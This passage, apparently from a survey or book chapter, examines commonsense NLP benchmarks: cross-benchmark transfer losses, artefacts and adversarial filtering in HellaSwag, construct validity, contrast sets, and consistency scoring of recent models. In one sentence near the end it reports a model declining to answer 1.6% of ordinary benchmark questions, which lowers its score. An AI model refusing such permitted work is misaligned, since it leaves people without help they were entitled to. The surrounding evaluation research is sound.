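| aNLI | the event that best explains two observations | 2 | 169,654 | 1,532 |
| HellaSwag | what comes next in a video caption or how-to article | 4 | 39,905 | 10,042 |
| PIQA | the way to reach a practical goal | 2 | 16,113 | 1,838 |
| Social IQA | the answer to a question about people's actions | 3 | 33,410 | 1,954 |
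| CycIC | the answer to a general question, often one word | 5 | 6,570 | 947 |

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset of the same name, includes an item in which a bearded man speaks to the camera and makes several faces. In the right ending, he holds up a razor and begins to shave. In one of the wrong endings, written by a language model, he "is then seen eating food on a ladder while still speaking". A CycIC item looks quite different: "Rob honoured Will. Cliff maligned Will. Who made Will feel happy?" The options are Joy, Rob, Cliff, Daisy and Charity.

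Kejriwal and Shen used a publicly available RoBERTa ensemble that other researchers had built. They changed the layout of the items, but not the content, so that each model could process the other benchmarks. Each row below represents one trained model.

| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 81.9% | 61.1% | 70.2% | 53.1% | 44.2% |
| HellaSwag | 68.1% | 83.5% | 69.9% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
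| PIQA | 68.0% | 56.4% | 75.6% | 51.0% | 37.1% |
| Social IQA | 68.8% | 60.4% | 68.7% | 76.9% | 50.8% |
| CycIC | 62.8% | 49.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 81.1% |

The model trained on CycIC did worst on every other benchmark. CycIC has by far the smallest training set, which may be part of the reason.

### Performance loss, with and without chance

To compare these drops, Kejriwal and Shen defined the performance loss as the share of the home-trained model's accuracy that disappears when the training set comes from another benchmark:

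$$PL = \frac{A_{\text{in}} - A_{\text{out}}}{A_{\text{in}}}$$

For the HellaSwag model tested on CycIC, this gives $(0.811 - 0.351)/0.811 = 0.57$, a loss of 57%. For the CycIC model tested on PIQA, it gives $(0.756 - 0.628)/0.756 = 0.17$, a loss of 17%.

The formula ignores the accuracy that a model would get by guessing. PIQA has two options, so a model that had learned nothing would still score about 50% there and show a loss of only 34%. A fairer measure counts only the accuracy above the chance level $c$:

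$$PL_c = \frac{A_{\text{in}} - A_{\text{out}}}{A_{\text{in}} - c}$$

By this measure, the CycIC model's drop on PIQA is half the maximum possible ($0.128/0.256$), and the HellaSwag model's drop on CycIC is 75% of the maximum. The table shows the average over the four transferred models for each test.

| Test | Chance | Average loss | Average loss above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 10% | 30% |
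| aNLI | 50% | 18% | 47% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 32% | 46% |
| Social IQA | 33% | 33% | 59% |
| CycIC | 20% | 48% | 64% |

Kejriwal and Shen remark that the loss is low on aNLI and higher on HellaSwag. After the correction the two losses are level, so the difference came from the number of options. The loss is still smallest on PIQA and largest on CycIC.

### Which questions the models got wrong

Two kinds of t-test check whether the differences in score are significant, but neither can show why accuracy fell. The first compares two models on the same questions, and all 20 drops were significant at the 99% level. The second compares one model's scores on two benchmarks. Most of these differences were also significant, but the one between the HellaSwag model's 83.5% on HellaSwag and its 68.1% on aNLI was not. That result is hard to believe, because with this many questions the two scores are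 about 12 standard errors apart.

Kejriwal and Shen also checked whether the models failed on the same questions. On aNLI and PIQA, whenever all four transferred models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer. This was inevitable because each question in these benchmarks has only two options, but Kejriwal and Shen suggest it reflects a "choice bias", meaning that the models tend to pick some options whatever the prompt is.

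On 25% of the HellaSwag questions, all four transferred models chose the right answer. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about 10%. Some questions are evidently easy for all four, either because of what RoBERTa learned in pre-training or because the benchmarks share some cues.

The errors on individual items are mixed. The CycIC model correctly picked a cargo aircraft as the biggest of a list that also included an oven, a bicycle, a desk and a bookcase, while the other four models all gave the same wrong answer. The PIQA model was wrong about whether to prepare carrots under boiling or cold water in the sink, but the four models trained on other benchmarks were right. Some items are poor, such as one from Social IQA in which Quinn has cried because no one loved them and the possible feelings afterwards are "depressed", "lonley" and "all alone".

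### Artefacts, format or content

Kejriwal and Shen conclude by elimination that the most plausible explanation for the pattern is some degree of dataset bias in the fine-tuned model. The benchmarks seem about equally difficult, since models tested on the benchmark they were trained on all score between 75% and 84%. The number of answer options does not explain the pattern either, because Social IQA has fewer options than HellaSwag but a higher performance loss.

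The researchers ruled out too few other explanations for poor performance on CycIC. In HellaSwag, a model chooses a sentence to continue a text about a filmed activity, whereas in CycIC it answers questions about sizes, dates and names by choosing among options of a word or two. A model that had learned HellaSwag exactly as intended might still do badly on CycIC.

A proper control would change one of these at a time. New items in HellaSwag's format, about the same activities but from a different collection process, would change the artefacts and little else, much as a second generator did for the logic puzzles. Rewriting CycIC questions as sentences to complete would change only the format. An easier check would be to train a model on the options alone, keep the test questions it gets wrong, and compare the home-trained and transferred models on those. If artefacts in the options give the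 home-trained model its advantage, most of that advantage should disappear.

Zellers and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment to the first control. They trained the larger BERT on SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, which has the same four-option format and partly the same source of video captions. This model scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, about 12 points below a BERT trained on HellaSwag itself. The gap is more than half of the HellaSwag-trained model's margin above chance. Format cannot explain the gap, but content still could, because SWAG contains no how-to articles and the SWAG-trained model scored only 28% on the HellaSwag questions taken from them.

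Shen and Kejriwal later tested for choice bias directly in *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models* (2022). They gave the same RoBERTa system each item's options with a prompt from an unrelated item and counted how often it still picked the original answer. The fourth column shows how much of the above-chance accuracy in the 2020 scores remained.

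| Benchmark | Right prompt | Wrong prompt | Share above chance kept | Average transfer loss above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 75.6% | 72% | 86% | 30% |
| HellaSwag | 83.5% | 61% | 62% | 46% |
| aNLI | 81.9% | 59% | 28% | 47% |
| Social IQA | 76.9% | 40% | 15% | 59% |

PIQA lost the least in transfer, but it should have lost the most if cues in the options caused the losses. The whole order is the reverse of what that explanation predicts, though four benchmarks are too few to be conclusive. The makers of all four used similar methods to filter out easy items, so the benchmarks may share some of the cues that remain. A model that learned to prefer well-formed options on one benchmark could then score higher on another, so good transfer would not prove common sense.

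As in NLI, it is sometimes legitimate to answer from only part of the input. For example, a person can reject an answer that involves boiling water from a sink without knowing that the goal is to prepare carrots.

In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) report that RoBERTa scored 73.5% on PIQA without the goals and 79.5% with them, although they found no single words that predicted the answers. On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, it scored only 21.8% from the options alone, where guessing among the five options gives 20%. Yet models trained on three other tasks scored only 29% to 55% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 73.8% for the model trained on it. Large transfer losses can therefore occur even on a benchmark where the options alone barely help a model find the answer.

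Models may do worse on a new commonsense benchmark partly because their training data lacks the content its answers require. In *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned two text-generating models to list typical answers to everyday questions. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed training examples whose answers shared words with the test answers, but not when they kept only the 39% of examples most similar to the test questions. One model had learned "cauliflower" as a vegetable people like to steam, and gave the same answer when asked for a vegetable as large as your head. The answer happened to be right, but a model trained on another benchmark would not have learned it from that example.

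### Training on several benchmarks

Other experiments from the same period found that training on some commonsense benchmarks does improve accuracy on others. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) trained a 770-million-parameter T5 on five commonsense benchmarks and then on a sixth. Whichever benchmark came sixth, accuracy on it was higher than after training on it alone, with gains ranging from 0.2 points on HellaSwag to 2 points on PIQA. Training first on GLUE's tasks helped less, and slightly lowered accuracy on HellaSwag. The other commonsense benchmarks helped more when data were scarce. With them, the model needed only about 5,000 CommonsenseQA examples to reach the accuracy that otherwise required 10,000.

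This counts against the idea that each benchmark teaches only its own artefacts. It is consistent with the losses that Kejriwal and Shen measured, because T5 still trained on the target benchmark at the end. The benefit may depend on that final training. *Cosmos QA* (2019), which introduced a reading benchmark, compared SWAG with a set of exam questions as preparation for the new task. It reports that BERT did better after the exam questions when tested without further training, but better after SWAG when it also trained on the new task. A direct transfer score can therefore rank the more useful training set second.

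*UnifiedQA* (2020) is stronger counter-evidence because its test datasets weren't used in training. On 9 of 12 such datasets, a model trained on several question formats beat every model trained on only one. It also handled questions with five or eight options after training on questions with four. Part of the problem with training on one benchmark seems to be the lack of varied formats.

It is less clear what the model carries over from one benchmark to another. In *What to Pre-Train on?* (2021), training RoBERTa on HellaSwag before COPA, a two-option test, raised its COPA score from 56.7% to 77.2%. *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works* (2021) questions whether such gains come from common sense, and proposes comparison tasks that resemble HellaSwag but use texts from no particular commonsense source.

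### Adversarial filtering

HellaSwag's makers knew about the artefacts in SNLI, so they had a language model write the wrong options instead of crowd workers. A procedure called adversarial filtering then chose which to keep. For SWAG, according to *SWAG* (2018), the filter started with 1,023 wrong endings per item and cut them to 9. It works in rounds:

1. Split the items at random into a training part and a test part.
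2. Train a classifier on the first part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the second part, replace the machine-written endings that the classifier easily detects with others from the pool.
4. Split the items again and repeat until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

Crowd workers then remove wrong endings that seem realistic.

The filter can remove a cue only if its classifier detects the cue and the pool contains better endings. SWAG met neither condition. Its classifiers were simple, and BERT soon scored 86.7%. Zellers and colleagues found that BERT still scored 74.8% when given only the endings, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending. When they ran the filter again with BERT as the classifier, accuracy on SWAG's endings stayed at about 75%, because the small language model's endings were not convincing enough. With endings from OpenAI's first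 GPT model, accuracy fell below 30%, close to guessing.

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT to filter them. For the how-to articles, filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, since a longer text gives GPT more chances to make a detectable mistake. People also need those mistakes to recognize the wrong endings, so the researchers chose two sentences. For the video captions, people at first got only 60% right. Replacing the realistic wrong endings raised this to 94%, but it also made the items easier for BERT. On the finished dataset, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%.

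That gap closed quickly, and by August 2020 the record on HellaSwag was 93.9%. Zellers and colleagues had extrapolated that matching people would take a billion hours of computing on one graphics processor, unless algorithms improved. RoBERTa beat the fine-tuned BERT without using HellaSwag's training set. In *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need* (2020), it chose the right ending 58.8% of the time when endings were scored by how predictable their words were. The researchers took this as a sign of strong bias and dropped SWAG and HellaSwag from their fine-tuning experiments.

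### HellaSwag and its relatives since 2025

Developers still report HellaSwag scores for new language models. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 public test items, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of two people. The model flagged utterly implausible wording among the wrong options in 85% of items. In one, a car seat's colour improves with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Language errors appear in the wrong options of 69% of items and in the right option of 24%. About 8% of items have more than one correct answer, and 1.1% have the wrong answer marked as best.

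These faults also limit the top score. If a perfect model had to guess between two good answers in 8% of items and got the 1.1% wrong, it would score about 95%. Scores of 92% and 94% are both so near this limit that the difference is weak evidence that one model has better common sense than the other.

Chizhov and colleagues then removed the prompts and tested models without any fine-tuning on the benchmark:

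| Model and benchmark | With prompt | Without prompt | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, HellaSwag | 92% | 70% | 25% |
| OLMo 2 32B, HellaSwag | 86% | 50% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 12B, HellaSwag | 79% | 65% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 12B, PIQA | 86% | 77% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Global PIQA (English) | 85% | 80% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B, WinoGrande | 59% | 50% | 50% |

The first two models saw all the options together and named one, and the table adds up their published accuracies. WinoGrande passes the check because its one-word options contain almost nothing to exploit, though Gemma barely beat chance on it even with the prompt. Global PIQA, a manually corrected successor to PIQA, has only 100 English items, too few to distinguish 80% accuracy from 85%.

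On average, 68% of the models' HellaSwag answers stayed the same without the prompt, and Chizhov and colleagues infer that the prompt plays no decisive role in those cases. The data don't fully support that inference, because a model can reach the same answer in two different ways, as RoBERTa did with SNLI's premises. Qwen missed 30% of the items without the prompt but got about five sixths of those right with it, so it does use the prompt when the options are not enough. The problem is more with the benchmark than the model, since most of Qwen's score could come from rejecting bad sentences and the total does not show how much of it does.

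Many of the answers that stayed the same when the prompt was removed were wrong. Memorised answers would not explain these errors, though the benchmark items are public and may have appeared in the models' pre-training data.

The cross-benchmark experiment cannot be repeated exactly with models that are only prompted, because they are not fine-tuned on a particular benchmark. Shen noted in *The Generalization and Robustness of Transformer-Based Language Models on Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) that the finding about RoBERTa had not been verified for GPT models. Better wrong options would help with any kind of model. For the Chinese part of *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025), a bilingual set of HellaSwag variants, annotators looked for endings that agree with common sense on their own and are wrong only because they do not fit the context, so they cannot be rejected without reading the prompt.

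## What a benchmark score can show about understanding

The larger RoBERTa scored 90.2% on MultiNLI. On HANS, by a rough estimate, it correctly classified 64% of the sentence pairs whose shared words suggest the wrong answer. Someone could cite the first score to argue that RoBERTa understood entailment, or the second to question it. Both scores are sound, so the dispute is about what they show.

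### From a score to a claim

Psychologists met this problem when they designed tests for traits nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They ask whether a test has construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon (say, multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task that stands in for it (grade-school word problems) and a metric (exact match with the answer). A score supports a claim about the phenomenon only if all three fit together.

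If someone claims that a model "understands entailment because it scores 90%" on MultiNLI, it is unclear what they mean by "entailment". It could be strict logical consequence or whatever a typical reader would conclude. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some regulators have argued that it does. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20% of the examples in several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous. A model can learn from the training set which answer crowd workers usually prefer, and may then match the majority label more often than a person who gives their own opinion. A model could therefore outscore humans by predicting annotators' answers well.

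The task must also cover the phenomenon being tested, a requirement psychologists call content validity. MultiNLI has hardly any pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong label, and the bound on in-distribution tests implies that a model could get all of them wrong with almost no effect on its score.

Two further checks compare the score with other measurements. Convergent validity means that the score rises and falls with scores on other tests of the same ability. MultiNLI and HANS scores were almost unrelated across the BERT runs of D'Amour and colleagues. This is only weak evidence against convergent validity, because those runs barely differed on MultiNLI, and both scores rose from BERT to RoBERTa. Discriminant validity means that the score does not reflect something other than that ability. MultiNLI does poorly on this check, because a classifier can score well above chance without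 seeing the premise.

The 90% score supports the claim that the model agrees with the majority of crowd workers on 90% of pairs collected the way MultiNLI's were. The broader claim that the model "understands entailment" needs other evidence, such as results on swapped subjects and objects, on new premises for the same hypothesis, and on numbers outside the training range.

Benchmark papers often skip this step. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they measured, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some of these judgements were hard to make, and reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. *Quantifying construct validity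 in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that AI researchers still mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself.

### Whether text can teach meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that better scores would not show that a model trained only on text understands language. They define meaning as a relation between language and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate. A language model's training text contains only the language side of this relation, so they conclude that the training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

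Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable carrying messages between two castaways on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other castaway and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't give useful advice because it has never connected those words with actual bears or sticks. Bender and Koller also cite BERT's failures on the mirrored arguments and on HANS as signs that its high scores had not come from understanding.

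Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts the argument under this definition of meaning but denies that it can be used to predict how well a model will do on text-only tasks. By this definition, a translation program that built a detailed internal model of the world from text, and consulted it for every sentence, would still translate without meaning. The argument also covers only models trained exclusively on text, and fine-tuned encoders have learned from labels too.

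Defenders of the argument could answer that the bear example is a prediction about behaviour in text: a system like the octopus should fail when a situation is new. Chatbots now easily give advice about bears, but this does little to test the prediction because they, unlike the octopus, have read a great deal about bears.

The experiments with BERT bear on a narrower question, whether BERT failed because it lacked contact with the world. That lack evidently did not cause the word-overlap errors, since more labelled sentences were enough to fix the subject-object swaps. It also cannot explain the failed transfer in the logic puzzles, where the words' ordinary meanings are irrelevant. These results need a different explanation even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning.

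Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, divide understanding into levels, each tied to what researchers can find inside a network. At the first level, the network has one internal feature for the many forms in which a thing or property appears. At the second, it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. At the third, which they call principled understanding, it relies on a compact mechanism that connects facts instead of memorising them. By this standard, a BERT that can compare numbers from 30 to 49 but not from 60 to 79 lacks principled understanding of numerical order, whatever its score in the training range.

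Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers who look inside a network risk finding a mechanism that contributes little to its output. BERT's knowledge of grammar may be an example, since BERT hardly used it on HANS.

### Better items or harder ones

Bowman and Dahl instead conclude from the failures of the BERT era that the tests were bad. They want a good score to imply robust performance within the test's domain, so a test should have too few artefacts for a system to come close to human scores by exploiting them. They also ask for reliable labels, enough examples to detect real differences, and no reward for harmful social biases. In their view, no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria in 2021.

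The number of examples becomes a problem as models improve. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors, 5%, as going from 80% to 81%. With an error rate $e$ and a difference $\delta$ to detect, the number of examples needed grows roughly as

$$n \propto \frac{e(1-e)}{\delta^2}, \qquad \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{0.001^2} \Big/ \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.01^2} \approx 12$$

so the later improvement takes about 12 times as many. Bowman and Dahl put it at two orders of magnitude, which would be right if the two better models disagreed with each other as often as the two weaker ones did. They estimate that a set of 500,000 examples, with ten annotators for each, would cost over a million dollars.

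A critic can reply that no amount of money can guarantee a valid test, since someone may always find another artefact. Bowman and Dahl concede that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures an ability. They answer that researchers can only test models on concrete benchmarks, and so have to make these measure the ability as closely as they can.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, also doubt that anyone can remove every gap from a dataset, and propose testing models on small variations of individual examples instead. An expert makes small edits to a test item, each of which changes the right answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. In one item, Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked" as an astronaut, and the question is which event came first. Replacing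 "once" with "before" reverses the order but keeps nearly every other word and any artefacts.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, including DROP, and found that one person could often write about 1,000 examples in a week. The experts did not look at a model's answers while writing, to avoid tailoring the sets to one model's quirks. Scores still fell by up to 25%. The researchers stress that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model has the wrong rule near that example, but a success does not show that the model would handle edits nobody tried.

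Contrast sets and name swaps detect opposite faults. A model that answered "entailment" to everything would pass any name-swap test, because its answers never change, but it would fail a contrast set. A model that changed its answer after every small edit could do well on a contrast set but badly on name swaps.

CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, combines both ideas. The tester lists capabilities that the task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes up to three kinds of test for each: simple examples with known answers, edits that should not change the answer, and edits that should change it in a known direction. For example, adding "I hated the food" to a restaurant review should not make a sentiment model rate the review more positively. The result is a table of failure rates by capability, which is much more informative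 to an engineer than a single average, but covers only the capabilities that the tester thought to list.

Other researchers made the tests harder by using a model to help create them. In adversarial data collection, a crowd worker writes examples, sees the model's answers immediately and tries to make it fail. Adversarial NLI and the DynaBench platform work this way, and HellaSwag's filter applied the same principle automatically. The method is appealing because it can keep producing difficult examples however good models become.

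But the resulting scores are hard to interpret. Suppose model A is wrong on 10% of all possible examples and a test consists only of those. A scores 0%. Model B is also wrong on 10%, but on unrelated examples, so it scores 90%. Bowman and Dahl worry that this rewards researchers for building models that are different from the target model without being better. The method can also remove the examples that test skills the target model already has, so the benchmark no longer measures those skills. Bowman adds that annotators often disagree for good reasons, so someone could build a test of this kind on which a careful person scores zero.

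### Old failures and new models

Bowman mainly criticizes how researchers cite negative results. In 2017, Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to SQuAD passages, and the F1 of the best system they studied, ReasoNet, which predates BERT, fell from 81 to 39. On the same altered passages, the smaller BERT fell from 87 to 64, and XLNet, a 2019 model, fell from 89 to 69. The error rate on these passages had halved in two years, though a loss of 20 points is still large. Papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current deep learning, usually without mentioning which model had failed.

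A slower version of the same thing happened with BERT. Bowman sampled ten papers at random from those analysing pre-trained models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Yet on SuperGLUE's pronoun test, with few training examples, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa scored 96%. A reader who surveyed the literature would have compared the successes of the newest models with the weaknesses of much older ones.

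He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it. He asks for no matching rule about successes, because developers repeat those with each new model anyway, but hardly anyone repeats the failures.

Bowman thinks it backfires to exaggerate systems' weaknesses, even a little, to discourage companies from using unreliable software. Operators who can see that a system works for their purposes will stop trusting researchers who say it understands nothing, and will then ignore their correct warnings about bias. He also argues that society will prepare badly for more capable systems if it underrates the present ones.

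Newer models sometimes have the same faults as older ones. RoBERTa retained part of BERT's overlap shortcut, and when *FLUKE* put unfamiliar names into texts, GPT-5's entity recognition changed almost as much as BERT's. But GPT-5 solved logic puzzles deeper than those on which BERT had failed to transfer. The age of a result is therefore a reason to repeat the test, but it doesn't predict the outcome.

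### Competence and performance

A failure can also mislead when the model is the right one. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between what a system knows (competence) and what it does on a given occasion (performance). Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect objects to fall and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

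Millière and Rathkopf apply this to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, without reference to human knowledge. They describe several things that can hide competence, including extra demands in the task. A model may give the wrong answer when asked which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, yet still assign a higher probability to the correct sentence. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the same can happen in tests of whether a model can follow a character's false belief. Too little computation can also hide competence, as when a model fails if it must answer at once but succeeds if it can first write out its reasoning.

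A model can also score poorly because its mechanisms interfere with each other. In one experiment, a small transformer had already learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier kept its test score low until further training removed those answers.

Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons between models and people. In one study, people beat language models at choosing the right verb form in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. This problem matters less for HANS, where people's errors, unlike BERT's, were spread evenly over both halves of the test.

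This distinction could excuse any failure, because a defender can always blame some hidden obstacle. Firestone's answer is to remove the obstacle and test again. Researchers once suspected that chimpanzees could not learn English only because their vocal tracts are wrong for it, so they taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract could not be the whole explanation. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) notes debate over whether the distinction suits AI models at all. It suggests treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance.

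Removing the obstacle is harder with fine-tuned encoders than it was with Nim, because the usual method is to train the model further. Training on even a few hundred examples, as with BERT's subject-object swaps, changes the model more than seeing a floating object changes a baby. Inoculation by fine-tuning has the same weakness.

The way a model splits text into tokens is another possible obstacle. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses models that miscount the letters in "strawberry", which a model may receive as "str", "aw" and "berry". The paper compares this to a limit of perception and argues that it supports no strong conclusion about a model's cognitive capacities. The way BERT splits numbers could be seen as a similar limit, but it did not stop BERT from comparing numbers within a wide training range. The splits may have made the general rule harder to learn, but a model that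 has not learned the rule lacks the competence, whatever the cause.

Critics can also err by measuring a machine against an exaggerated idea of human ability, a mistake that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes one form of it, in which critics dismiss human mistakes as slips but treat a model's mistakes as proof of incompetence.

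### Scoring consistency

An average over single items cannot distinguish a model that always fails on one kind of question from one that occasionally slips on every kind. Gardner and colleagues therefore also measure consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right. If a model is right on each item with probability $p$, independently of the others, its consistency on sets of $k$ items is $p^k$. With 90% accuracy and five variants,

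$$0.9^5 = 0.59$$

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Take 1,000 sets of five, which makes 5,000 items and 500 errors:

| Where the 500 errors fall | Sets entirely right |
|---|---|
| All in the same 100 sets | 90% |
| Independently | 59% |
| Never two in the same set | 50% |

A drop from 90% to 59% is thus no evidence of a hidden weakness. If errors are independent, a model that answers each version of a question correctly 90% of the time will get all five versions right 59% of the time. Consistency adds information when it differs from 59%. A figure near 90% would mean that the model gets certain questions wrong in every version, as it would if it lacked a skill.

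A shortcut can push consistency below the value expected if a model's answers to the two versions were independent. On the mirrored arguments, a model that ignores the claim gives the same answer to both versions, so it scores 50% on single items but never gets both versions right, whereas random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied consistency scoring to 18 current models. Its benchmark has 136 families of four prompts, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as the names, the order of clauses or the picture. More than half of the 544 prompts include an image. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

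Each model answered every prompt six times. If $c$ of the six answers are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

which is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. The family score is the product over its four prompts. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right, or 96%, therefore scores only 33% on that family. These are the five best models:

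| Model | One try | Four tries at one prompt | Four tries at all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The last column averages 86%. If all 16 answers had failed independently at each model's single-try rate, it would have averaged about 60%, so the errors are far from independent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model gets wrong every time, and the other half from prompts with mixed results.

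Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying capability, because they get at least one of 16 answers right in essentially every family. That test is very easy to pass, since someone tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions would pass it 65,535 times in 65,536. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is right on 69% of single tries, passes it in 99% of families. A model that fails a prompt on all six tries may well be unable to do what that prompt requires.

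Changing the amount of reasoning is a better test of competence, since the model and the questions stay the same. With low instead of high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. The additional failures on mathematical and rule-following tasks look like a limit on performance. More reasoning did little for vision, which suggests that the model had not perceived the picture correctly. Refusals also lower a score without showing whether the model could solve the problems. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

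In 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a riddle after someone had changed a key detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors are the closest to the old shortcuts, since BERT's reliance on shared words also let a familiar pattern outweigh what the text said. But 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which have no counterpart in text encoders. None of these models had trained on a labelled training set for the benchmark, so they could not have picked up crowd workers' habits from one.

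The errors are also distributed differently. In its best-known run, BERT got all 1,000 of HANS's subject-object swaps wrong. Among the 12 best models here, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failed prompt, and the model solved the other three on all six tries. Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing others in the same family, which is hard to explain by a single wrong rule for that kind of task.

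Under Bowman's rule, a report of these results should also say that the questions were meant to trick models like these. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it, so an error rate of 2% to 4% does not estimate how often the best models fail on ordinary simple questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the prompts were finished, which reduces the unfairness of this selection to them but does not eliminate it.

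The human comparison needs care too. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper, and they were right 90.8% of the time on the questions in the final benchmark. The five best models scored higher on the benchmark as a whole, even though it includes only questions that at least three of the four people solved. If a person's errors were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. People would probably repeat a correct answer more reliably than that, but no one tested this.

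Those volunteers also did not attempt the variants, which make up three quarters of the benchmark. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three prompts caused little trouble. Kelly and colleagues checked that item by hand and found it unambiguous. Giving it to a few people who had not seen it before would be a better check on whether the models share a blind spot or the question is flawed.
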